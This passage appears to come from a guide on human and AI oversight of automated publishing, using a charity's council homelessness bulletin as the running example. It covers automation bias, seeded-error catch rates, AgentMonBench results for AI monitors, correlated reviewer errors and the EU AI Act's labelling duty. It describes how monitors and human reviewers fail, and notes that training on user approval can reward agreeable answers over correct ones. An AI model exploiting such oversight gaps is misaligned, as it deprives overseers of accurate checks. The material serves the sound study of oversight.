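An earthquake warning has to arrive before the shaking does. The most damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second. If someone took a minute to approve an alert, the waves would cover 210 kilometres in that time, and the people nearest the earthquake would get no warning.

Google's warning system for Android phones detects earthquakes from the phones' own movement. Allen, Barski and colleagues (2025), in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, report that it had sent alerts for 1,279 events by March 2024, and that only three were false. Thunderstorms caused two, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third.

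The worst known failure of Google's system came in February 2023, when it badly underestimated a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey and sent its strongest alert to only 469 people, although about 10 million could have received one. Requiring a person to approve alerts would not have helped, because approval can only block alerts the software proposes, and it never proposed the missing ones.

False alarms still happen. In December 2025 the USGS's system warned people in Nevada and California of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that had not occurred, and the USGS cancelled the alert.

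### Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes, short texts that correct or explain a post. Since 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes, but only people can rate them, and a note appears publicly only if its ratings are good enough.

Counting votes would let the larger political camp decide. X instead looks for notes that people with different views find helpful, using a model that predicts each rating:

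rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating, and *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater usually is. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints estimated from past ratings. *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for viewpoint. X generally shows a note if *i*ₙ reaches about 0.4.

Suppose a note has a viewpoint of 0.8. Viewpoint then adds 0.56 to the predicted rating from a rater at 0.7 and subtracts 0.56 from the predicted rating from a rater at −0.7. If only raters on the note's side like it, shared viewpoint explains their good ratings and *i*ₙ stays low. *i*ₙ rises when raters on the other side rate the note higher than predicted.

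Humans are in the loop, since no note appears until people have rated it. But no single rater is responsible for the decision or has to open the note's sources, so an error that both camps find plausible can be published.

Agreement also takes time to reach. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that reposts fell by about 46 per cent once a post had a note. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

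The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90 per cent never appeared publicly. One account that behaved like a bot wrote over 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, and only about 3 per cent appeared. AI can write far more notes than volunteers can, but it does not add raters, so good notes may take longer to appear if raters have to sort through many more drafts.

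### When a publisher can do without a sign-off

These examples suggest that publishing without a sign-off is easier to defend when the wording follows a narrow template, the input is reliable, waiting would cause harm, and a correction can quickly reach the people who saw the error.

| Publication | Wording | Input | Harm from waiting | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings stories | Template | Structured financial data | Investors get the news later | Goes to AP's customers |
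| Earthquake warnings | Fixed message | Networks of sensors | People may be injured | Goes to the same phones |
| Community Notes | Free text | Any source the writer chooses | A false post keeps spreading | X can remove the note |
| Council bulletin | Could use a template | 40 different pages and files | Very little | Misses many people who saw a copy |

Earthquake warnings meet all four conditions for publishing without human review. The case is also strong for earnings stories, as long as tests hold back unusual ones. There is good reason to keep human ratings for Community Notes, because the notes are free text and can draw on any source, even though waiting for ratings has a downside.

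The charity could meet the first condition by using the same sentences each month and letting the agent fill in only the numbers. Wikipedia similarly limits its bots by approving each one for a specific task. But the charity should keep the sign-off, because the councils' files are too varied to count as reliable input and a monthly bulletin can wait a day. Without sign-off, the agent can publish only a fixed notice that the bulletin will be late.

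### Signing off the council bulletin

The charity names one analyst to sign each bulletin and a deputy to sign when the analyst is away. If neither is available, the agent posts the notice of delay. If possible, the person who signs should not be the one who decided that month's doubtful cases, because people easily overlook their own mistakes.

In the earlier cost calculation, a two-minute check cost £2 and a sign-off cost £150. At that rate the analyst has 150 minutes. Comparing the 40 counts behind the headline with their sources takes 80, which leaves 70 for everything else:

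1. Before reading the bulletin, the analyst opens the saved file from each council and compares its count of households in temporary accommodation with the agent's table. Reading the text first could make a wrong figure seem more believable.
2. The analyst checks that the bulletin follows the analysis plan and mentions any change of definition.
3. The analyst compares each sentence with the table, including the month, the definition and the direction of change.
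4. The analyst opens every link and reads the passage that should support the sentence.
5. The analyst looks for small counts, and for totals that would reveal one if a reader subtracted figures the councils have published.
6. The analyst signs with their name and the date, or sends the bulletin back with a reason.

The publishing program then calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the approved text, chart or data file. The program posts the bulletin only if the fingerprint still matches. Any later edit, by the agent or a colleague, cancels the approval, and the analyst has to sign again. To save time, the program can highlight the changed lines. Small edits should not be exempt, since ENISA's faulty footnotes came from a process in which AI was supposed to make only minor revisions.

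If someone reports an error after publication, any member of staff may take the bulletin down, but only the analyst or deputy may put it back. For a material error, the corrected bulletin goes up at the same address with a notice at the top:

> The 22 October bulletin was corrected on 28 October. It gave 9,310 households in temporary accommodation, but the correct figure is 9,000. The number fell by 100 from the previous month rather than rising by 210.

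The charity emails this notice to its subscribers, to the 40 councils and to any journalist it knows has used the figure. It also corrects the data file and adds the revision date there, because a script or an AI assistant may read the file without opening the bulletin. The wrong version stays in an archive, clearly marked as withdrawn, so that people who quoted it can see what changed. A spelling mistake needs only a new signature, and a small numerical error needs a dated note on the page but no email.

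The charity has to respond differently if a figure identifies someone. It should immediately take down the bulletin and the data file, keep the figure out of the public archive, and ask websites that copied it to delete it. In the public notice, the charity should say only that it removed a figure to protect privacy, because naming the council or the table would show readers where to look in the remaining copies.

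## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The case for the charity's sign-off assumed that the analyst catches 60 per cent of material errors. That figure was invented, and the real one could be much lower. People tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they become less careful as approvals mount up (approval fatigue).

### Why oversight may fail

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in industrial control rooms. Engineers automate most of a job because they consider machines more reliable than people, then ask people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. As the machine improves, the operators get less practice, but the failures left for them are the hardest. Similarly, after a year in which the agent has read every file, the charity's analyst has to notice that it read the wrong line of one PDF.

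In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking that the policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would make agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system. By that standard, the charity should measure the share of errors the analyst catches before it assures its trustees that a person checks everything.

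Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. They argue that prolonged use of agents wears down the attention, judgement and expertise people need to oversee them.

Their paper is a review with no new experiment. Decades of research on other kinds of automation support the claim that people who monitor a reliable machine become less watchful. For language models, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thinner. It includes programmers' own accounts and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. To support their central claim, Mitchell and colleagues would need a measurement of the share of errors that the same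 reviewers catch before and after months of overseeing agents, and they report none.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on users' reactions. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and developers count each approval as a success, training will favour summaries that discourage checking. This is plausible, but the paper does not show that it has happened.

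Mitchell and colleagues discuss three objections, including that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while it is still working. That reply is convincing for an agent that edits a live database, but weaker for the charity's analyst, who has a day to check a finished table.

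Better explanations and logs help reviewers, but an explanation can also make them trust the agent's output more than they should, and reviewers still get tired however the information is displayed.

Data work would still need oversight even if developers aligned AI systems with what people want, because an agent that fully shares the charity's aims can still misread a PDF. This answers the last objection, that alignment will make oversight unnecessary. Another answer is that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable answers over correct ones.

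### Experiments with people who check an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people find an agent's errors. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who already knew about agents. The agent worked in a web browser, and Microsoft's Magentic-UI interface showed a written log of its steps with screenshots.

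In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

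The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished job. Participants saw an answer and had to decide whether it was correct.

| Summary of the agent's work | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of its steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

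Each summary came with its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows a sensible plan without showing how badly the agent carried out one step.

In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary log and 37 of 48 with the new display. Going by the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with each display, so the gain came from accepting two more right answers.

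With the new display, participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. Participants who missed an error were more confident in their verdict with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The green ticks may have contributed, because the checklist showed a requirement as met whenever the agent had logged it as met. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' reply about better tools.

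Many participants checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. An analyst who adds up the charity's 40 counts again would also miss the error, because the addition is correct but one of the counts is wrong. The charity can't assume the study's catch rate of 54 per cent. Reading one count in one file is easier than checking an answer that draws on several web pages. But half of the answers in the study were wrong, and an analyst who rarely meets an error will probably be less alert.

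*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a theoretical article on software security, cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think their code was secure. It also cites research in which both experts and beginners showed automation bias, and training did little to remove it. The closest evidence for data analysis comes from Miao and colleagues, whose expert panels found no major error in most of the analyses that agents had steered towards a given belief.

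Earlier research also suggests that adding a person doesn't always improve the result. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. These experiments predate today's agents, and most involved a single decision rather than a long job. They still suggest that the charity's analyst should concentrate on checking how the agent read difficult PDFs, because a person is probably better at reading them.

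### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic has published data on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. The study drew on millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent carry out every action without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions. This share rises as users gain experience.

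Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. People with around ten sessions did so in 5 per cent of turns and more experienced users in about 9 per cent, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of Anthropic's text. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they stop approving each action and instead step in when they want to. This moves them from in the loop to on the loop.

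This may be a sensible response to approval fatigue, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But the data do not measure whether users catch more errors. Someone may interrupt because they have changed their mind, and the people who keep using the agent may have differed from the others at the start. Programmers also often learn of the agent's mistakes because the program crashes, whereas a misread count would give the charity's analyst no reason to interrupt.

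### What a useful check requires

Ghanem lists conditions that a human review must meet to add anything, and suggests a way to monitor each one. The table applies the main conditions to the charity.

| Condition | What the charity does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The analyst regularly collects a few councils' figures without the agent | The analyst finds few errors when working unaided |
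| Time | The analyst has two minutes for each headline count | Difficult files take no longer than easy ones |
| Access to sources | The analyst opens the saved file, not the agent's summary of it | The log shows approvals for files that nobody opened |
| Judging first | The analyst records a count before seeing the agent's | The analyst never disagrees with the agent |
| Practice | A colleague sometimes adds known errors | The analyst finds fewer of them over time |
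| Authority | The analyst can delay the bulletin | Rejecting a figure takes much more work than approving it |

The last row matters because the review process itself can encourage approval, even if the reviewer is competent and has every source at hand. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, an opinion piece from the University of Kent, describes a reviewer with dozens of cases waiting who can approve one with a single click but has to write a justification to reject it.

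Some of these conditions have experimental support, though nobody has tested Ghanem's whole list together. Ghanem cites work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people rely less on a wrong answer if they have to form their own judgement before seeing it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems that require this. Ghanem also reports that experts who had stopped paying attention to a reliable machine became vigilant again when its reliability varied, which is a reason for reviewers to practise on seeded errors.

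Judging first adds only a little time to the charity's sign-off, which already includes 80 minutes for comparing 40 counts with their sources. The analyst can open each file, type in the number of households in temporary accommodation, and let a program compare it with the agent's count, instead of comparing the two by eye. An error then gets through only if the analyst and the agent make the same mistake, or if the analyst wrongly accepts the agent's count when the two differ.

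The method does not work for everything. The analyst cannot write an independent bulletin every month to compare with the agent's, but can at least work out from the table whether the total rose or fell, and by how much, before reading the agent's sentence about it.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

A seeded error is one that someone deliberately places in the work to see whether the reviewer finds it. Without seeded errors, the charity learns only about errors that the analyst catches or readers later report. It cannot calculate a catch rate because it does not know how many errors nobody noticed.

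Suppose a colleague adds five errors a month to the analyst's copy of the table, and over four months the analyst catches 12 of the 20. The estimated catch rate is 12 ÷ 20 = 60 per cent. With only 20 errors, luck has a large influence, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. An analyst with a true rate of 36 per cent would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of catching 12 or more, and one with a true rate of 81 per cent would have the same chance of catching 12 or fewer. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 50 to 70 per cent.

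Even the wide interval is enough for some decisions. By the earlier calculation, a sign-off that catches between 36 and 81 per cent of errors saves between £360 and £810 a month and costs £150, so the charity can keep it. But 20 errors are far too few to show whether a new checklist has raised the catch rate from 60 to 70 per cent.

An overall catch rate can also hide a weakness with one type of error. The analyst might have caught nine of ten misread lines but only three of ten changes of definition. Spending more time on the counts would do little to catch more changes of definition, but a program that highlights new footnotes might help a lot.

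The measured catch rate depends on which errors the colleague seeds. If the colleague adds a zero to a count, almost anyone will notice, and the measured rate will be too high. Better errors to seed are the number of children in place of the number of households, last month's count from an old file, or a provisional figure without its caveat. The colleague should also record how often the analyst rejects a correct figure, because an analyst who rejects every figure will catch every error.

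The analyst should know that the charity uses seeded errors, but not which month or which figures contain them. Knowing this may make the analyst more careful than usual, so the measured share of errors caught could still be somewhat too high. The colleague keeps a list of the seeded errors, and the publishing program blocks any table that still contains one.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses errors seeded as a test should take a break, change tasks or retrain. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the scores to judge staff, reviewers may learn to look for typical seeded errors and neglect other kinds.

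### Models that point out decisions to verify

Software might help by directing the analyst to the decisions that most need checking. Sun and colleagues published AgentMonBench in October 2026 to test whether language models can do this. They call a model in this role a monitor. The benchmark has three parts, with 100 examples each:

- **SpecGAP:** The researchers removed four or five requirements from the document that describes a piece of software. The monitor reads the document and the code, and has to find choices in the code that the document no longer covers.
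- **SilentSwap:** The document is complete, but the researchers changed the code in five places so that it does something different from what the document describes. The software still passes its existing tests. The monitor has to find the five changes.
- **FeedbackTrace:** The monitor reads the log of a real session between a programmer and a coding agent, up to the moment before the programmer objected to something. It has to identify the decision that the programmer should have been asked to confirm, and cite evidence from the log.

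Each part has three scores from 0 to 1. For scores that depend on meaning, the researchers average the judgments of two other language models. Fixed rules determine the three scores marked with an asterisk.

| Part | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Semantic F1 | Whether the monitor finds the missing requirements without reporting false ones |
| SpecGAP | Question quality | Whether its questions would settle the requirements it found |
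| SpecGAP | Localization F1* | Whether it points to the right code |
| SilentSwap | Localization score* | How far the lines it names overlap with the changed lines |
| SilentSwap | Localization correctness | 1 if all five locations are right, 0.5 for three or four, otherwise 0 |
| SilentSwap | Change correctness | 1 if it explains all five changes fully, 0.5 for four, otherwise 0 |
| FeedbackTrace | Verification point alignment | 1 if it describes the right decision fully, 0.5 if partly, otherwise 0 |
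| FeedbackTrace | Evidence support score | 1 if its evidence is direct and sufficient, 0.5 if it is only relevant, otherwise 0 |
| FeedbackTrace | Evidence hit rate* | The share of examples in which it cites at least one correct piece of evidence |

Semantic F1 combines precision, the share of reported findings that are correct, with recall, the share of removed requirements that the monitor identifies. Suppose the researchers removed five requirements and the monitor reports six findings, of which three match fully, one matches partly and two are wrong. A partial match counts as half, so the matches total 3.5. Precision is 3.5 ÷ 6 = 0.58 and recall is 3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.70. F1 is 2 × 0.58 × 0.70 ÷ (0.58 + 0.70), or about 0.64.

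Sun and colleagues also built an "evidence-grounded behavior graph" to help the monitor. For a session log, an ordinary program groups each request with the agent's actions and its reply, then sorts these groups by task. For code, the program links related pieces and matches them with passages in the document. The monitor reads this organised version and can trace every item back to its source. The table gives results for four of the eight models, first without the graph and then with it.

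| Monitor | SpecGAP, semantic F1 | SilentSwap, localization score | FeedbackTrace, alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.48 |

The graph helps most with finding the right place in the code. It helps less with working out which decision a person would want to confirm, and no model scored above 0.52 on that. When the researchers examined the FeedbackTrace failures of three models that had used the graph, the model had the relevant evidence every time, so difficulty finding it does not explain the weaker results. The monitors ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

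Monitors also raise false alarms. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that did not. Without the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 90 per cent of the first group and 88 per cent of the second, so its alarms barely distinguished the two. With the graph, GLM-5.3 raised an alarm in 54 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second. If a monitor had the same rates on the charity's 200 figures, two of them wrong, it would flag about 33 figures and find one of the two errors.

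That calculation is only an illustration, because AgentMonBench covers just software engineering, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether the results carry over to data analysis. A programmer's document often states exactly what the code should do, but a council's footnote may not make clear what was counted.

The test closest to data work was a set of five research tasks, which OpenAI's coding agent Codex did once with the graph and once without. In one task, Codex without the graph added 80 examples to a model's training data and chose the resulting model, which scored 75 per cent, over the original, which scored 72. With the graph, it found that eight of the 80 were altered copies of records reserved for testing, reported this and kept the original model. This was a useful catch, but five pairs of runs are too few to show how often the tool would help catch such errors.

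### A second AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer can also check the figures themselves. It can read all 200 and every footnote each month without tiring. But it can still approve most wrong answers, as Sourati and colleagues' verifying agent did. One possible reason is that it makes the same mistakes as the agent it reviews.

Ghanem explains the problem with a formula from earlier research on software reliability. Let *b* be the chance that the agent gets a particular item wrong, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses an error in that item. If the agent and the reviewer make their mistakes independently on any given item, the average chance that an error gets past both is

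E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The first part is the product of the two average rates. The covariance is positive if items that are hard for the agent are also hard for the reviewer.

Suppose ten of the 40 councils publish confusing PDFs. The agent misreads the headline count in 10 per cent of these and makes no errors elsewhere, so its average error rate is 2.5 per cent. The reviewer misses 80 per cent of errors in the confusing PDFs and would miss none elsewhere, so the average miss rate across the 40 councils is 20 per cent. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.5 per cent, or 0.2 undetected errors a month among the 40 counts. The correct figure is 10 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.8, four times as high.

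Ghanem proposes to measure this factor by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on independently seeded errors. Here the ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the reviewer and the agent fail independently. If a colleague spread seeded errors evenly over the 40 councils, they would measure a catch rate of 80 per cent, although the reviewer catches only 20 per cent of the agent's own errors. The charity should therefore base some seeded errors on the agent's past mistakes.

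Using a different model helps, but the benefit is limited because different models can make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites an experiment in which coding agents wrote many versions of the same program. Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study, combining five models brought less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their errors were independent. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so using another company's model is weak evidence that the mistakes will differ. Ghanem also cites research which found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, and that models favour their own output when they act as judges. Some of these studies are preprints, and most concern programming.

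People are not necessarily independent of the agent either. A confusing PDF can mislead a person too, and an analyst who sees the agent's count first may adopt its interpretation. Ghanem therefore prefers ordinary programs wherever they can do the job, because a test that counts councils does not have a language model's tendencies. However, such a test can only compare the work with a rule. If the charity's plan defines temporary accommodation wrongly, the agent, the AI reviewer and the test can all follow it perfectly, so someone at the charity has to decide what the bulletin should count.

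The charity can use an AI reviewer the same way it uses the analyst's own reading. A model from another company reads each saved file without seeing the first agent's table, and a program compares the two sets of figures. Any disagreement goes on the analyst's list of exceptions, but the analyst should still check headline counts when the figures agree.

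## What laws and official guidance require

An AI reviewer can help the charity find errors, but its checks do not count as human review under EU law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

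### A label or a review

Article 50(4) does not ban publishing unchecked AI text, so the charity's agent could write the bulletin and post it at once, as long as readers see the label. The charity can leave the label off only if the bulletin has been reviewed and someone has editorial responsibility for it. If the charity accepts responsibility but nobody reads the bulletin first, the bulletin still needs a label.

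This is how the article applies to the three arrangements for oversight:

- **Human in the loop:** the charity can omit the label if the analyst's review is thorough enough.
- **Human on the loop:** it needs the label, because being able to stop an agent is different from examining what it wrote.
- **After-the-fact review:** it needs the label from the moment the bulletin appears, because readers must learn of the AI's role no later than when they first see the text.

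The label tells readers how the text was produced, not whether it is accurate. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, states that the label is not meant to inform people about trustworthiness. A labelled bulletin with the false total of 9,310 households would therefore comply with Article 50(4). It seems an unlabelled one would also comply if its analyst had seriously checked the facts but missed the error, because the exception depends on the review and not on its result.

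A label costs almost nothing, whereas the charity's sign-off costs £150 a month, so Article 50(4) gives the charity little financial reason to review anything. The loss that a review can prevent is still the better reason to do one.

### Who has to comply

The duty falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. In the council example, the charity is the deployer. The analyst is not a separate deployer, and a newspaper that merely reprints the bulletin is not a deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026, explain these terms. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

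The Act also covers an organisation outside the EU if it foresees that people in the EU will use the AI's output. A British charity that emails its bulletin to subscribers in Dublin would probably have to comply. A charity that only posts its bulletin on a public website might also have to, because the Commission treats posting a deep fake on the open internet as distributing it in the EU. The Act does not cover a charity whose text reaches EU readers only through channels it could neither foresee nor control.

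Authorities can fine an offender up to €15 million or, if it is a business, 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. If a charity with an income of €1 million counted as a small enterprise, its maximum fine would be €30,000.

### Which texts count

The European Commission considers a text published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. A note on an organisation's internal network is not published, and neither is a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked. Article 50(4) therefore does not require a label when an AI assistant repeats an outdated figure to one user.

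The text must also aim to inform the public, which means communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, the environment and economic developments that people may want to debate. Purely local matters count too. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and a listed company's report to investors. A bulletin on how many households 40 councils have placed in temporary accommodation clearly qualifies.

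The guidelines also give an example that resembles automated statistical publishing. A meteorological institute posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media, with advice on precautions. The institute must label the message unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. In a separate example, AI-generated safety warnings need no label because a public official approves them before they go out and the civil protection agency takes responsibility for them.

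Under the two examples, the institute can choose according to the time available, so the rule does not force it to delay urgent warnings. It can send a labelled warning immediately if a storm is ten minutes away, or have a forecaster check the message first if the storm is due tomorrow.

### What a reviewer has to do

For the exception to apply, the reviewer must deliberately examine the substance of the text and have relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The European Commission requires the reviewer to check the facts at a minimum. The alternative to human review is editorial control, in which an editor with real authority can approve, change or reject the text based on its substance. Editorial control also includes checking facts and making sure sources are trustworthy.

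Several common practices fall short:

- checking only spelling, grammar or format;
- having an editorial policy but not applying it to the text;
- leaving the review to software, including another AI system;
- approving the text without engaging with its content.

One of the Commission's examples combines two of these failures. An AI system reviews and edits articles that another AI system wrote, and a human editor then quickly checks their grammar. The publisher has to label those articles. The charity can still have a second model read the councils' files, but this does not count towards the exception.

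The charity's sign-off should meet the standard, because the analyst knows the subject, checks the facts against their sources and can reject the bulletin. Sign-off by a web editor who knows nothing about homelessness statistics would probably not meet it, however carefully they read the bulletin.

The guidelines do not specify how many facts the reviewer must check. The charity's analyst compares only the 40 headline counts with their sources, which is easy to defend if the bulletin's text discusses only those counts. If a sentence reports a rise in rough sleeping, the analyst should also check the counts behind it.

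### Edits after sign-off

The exception no longer applies if an AI system substantively changes a text after a person has signed it off, because the public would then read a version that nobody had reviewed. The European Commission counts adding to the text and rewording it as substantive changes.

Suppose the analyst approves the sentence "The number of households in temporary accommodation fell by 100 in councils that reported in both months," and the agent then shortens it to "Homelessness fell by 100." The new sentence makes a much broader claim, which the analyst never approved, so the charity would have to review the bulletin again or label it.

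The guidelines do not define "substantive" for this purpose. They make a similar distinction for a different duty, which requires developers of AI systems to mark output so that software can recognise it. Under that duty, correcting grammar and changing a file format count as standard editing, but summarising or rewriting a text so that its meaning changes does not. Many edits will fall between these examples.

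The charity cancels the approval whenever a single character changes, so it doesn't have to decide whether a rewording has changed the meaning, which no program can do reliably. This rule is stricter than the Act, but a program can enforce it.

### How far a rule about text reaches tables

Most of the council bulletin consists of numbers, but Article 50(4) refers to text. The European Commission's guidelines define text as characters or numbers in a particular order that people can read and interpret, so a table is not exempt just because it contains numbers. However, this definition comes from the part of the guidelines on developers' duty to mark output. Under that same part, developers need not mark output that only reproduces or arranges existing content, data that a system extracts and structures for internal analysis without summarising it, or short sequences of numbers.

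If the same exclusions apply to published text, which the guidelines do not say, different parts of the bulletin get different treatment:

- **Counts copied from the councils' files** probably need no label, because the agent only reproduces them.
- **Totals that an ordinary script adds up** need none, because no AI system generated them.
- **A count that the agent estimated for a missing council** may need one, because the number did not exist before.
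- **Sentences that the agent wrote** clearly need one.
- **Fixed sentences that people wrote and a script fills with numbers** probably need none.
- **A bar chart** needs none, because Article 50(4) covers images only if they are deep fakes, which falsely appear to show real people, objects, places or events.

Under this interpretation, the charity could publish a table and a few template sentences without a label or a review, even though an agent had read all 200 figures and misread one. The rule would then protect least against the kind of error most likely to reverse the headline.

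The gap narrows once the agent writes a sentence about the total. Someone checking "The number rose to 9,310" has to trace the figure back to the 40 counts. The simplest policy for the charity is to treat the bulletin, including the table, as one text and review or label all of it.

### What the Code of Practice asks publishers to document

An organisation can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to show that it complies with Article 50(4). The Commission judged the Code adequate for this purpose on 8 July 2026, and a board of representatives from EU countries agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Code is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act, according to its question-and-answer page.

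Media companies that already follow professional editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories of the Code that want to omit the label need a written policy. It must at least give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and summarise the staff and procedures that ensure a proper review before publication. Signatories must also publish contact details for the person, organisation or function responsible.

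The European Commission's Code explicitly does not require a record of each review, which keeps the burden on small publishers low. A charity could therefore have a complete policy, with a named editor and a sensible procedure, but no evidence that anyone opened any of the sources for the October bulletin. The guidelines reject cursory approval, but a policy alone cannot show whether an approval was cursory.

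The Code also contains a loosely worded definition that could mislead a publisher. It applies the labelling rules to text that nobody has reviewed "and where no natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility". Read literally, that would exempt an unreviewed bulletin as long as the charity accepted responsibility for it. But the Code does not replace the Act, which exempts a text only if someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes responsibility for it.

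Publishers who use the label must place it where readers will notice it without clicking, for example near the headline. The label must show the letters "AI" in capitals, and the EU provides a free icon. Signatories document how they apply labels and may include real examples. If only part of a text comes from an AI system, they may label just that part.

By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed the part of the Code for deployers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and a Romanian county council, but no national statistical office. Organisations that do not sign have to show that they comply in another way. The Commission suggests that they compare their measures with those in the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

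The question-and-answer page also mentions a transitional period until 2 December 2026 for AI systems already on the market. The later guidelines clarify that this applies only to the developers' duty to mark output. Publishers have had to label or review their AI-generated text since 2 August, even if they use an older system. This includes text generated before that date but published afterwards.

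### When heavier duties apply

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that decide who gets a job, a school place or a public benefit, and safety components of products such as machinery. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

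Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a person gives explicit consent, but that person can then demand that a human intervene. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more such decisions. It treats a decision as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, and a token approval does not count as meaningful involvement.

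Most statistical publishing falls outside both sets of rules because it describes groups and makes no decisions about individuals. The council bulletin may influence a budget, but it does not determine whether a family gets a flat. If a council used the same agent to rank families on its waiting list, both sets of rules could apply. Other parts of data-protection law still cover the bulletin if the charity stores personal records or publishes a count that identifies someone.

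### What the security agencies recommend

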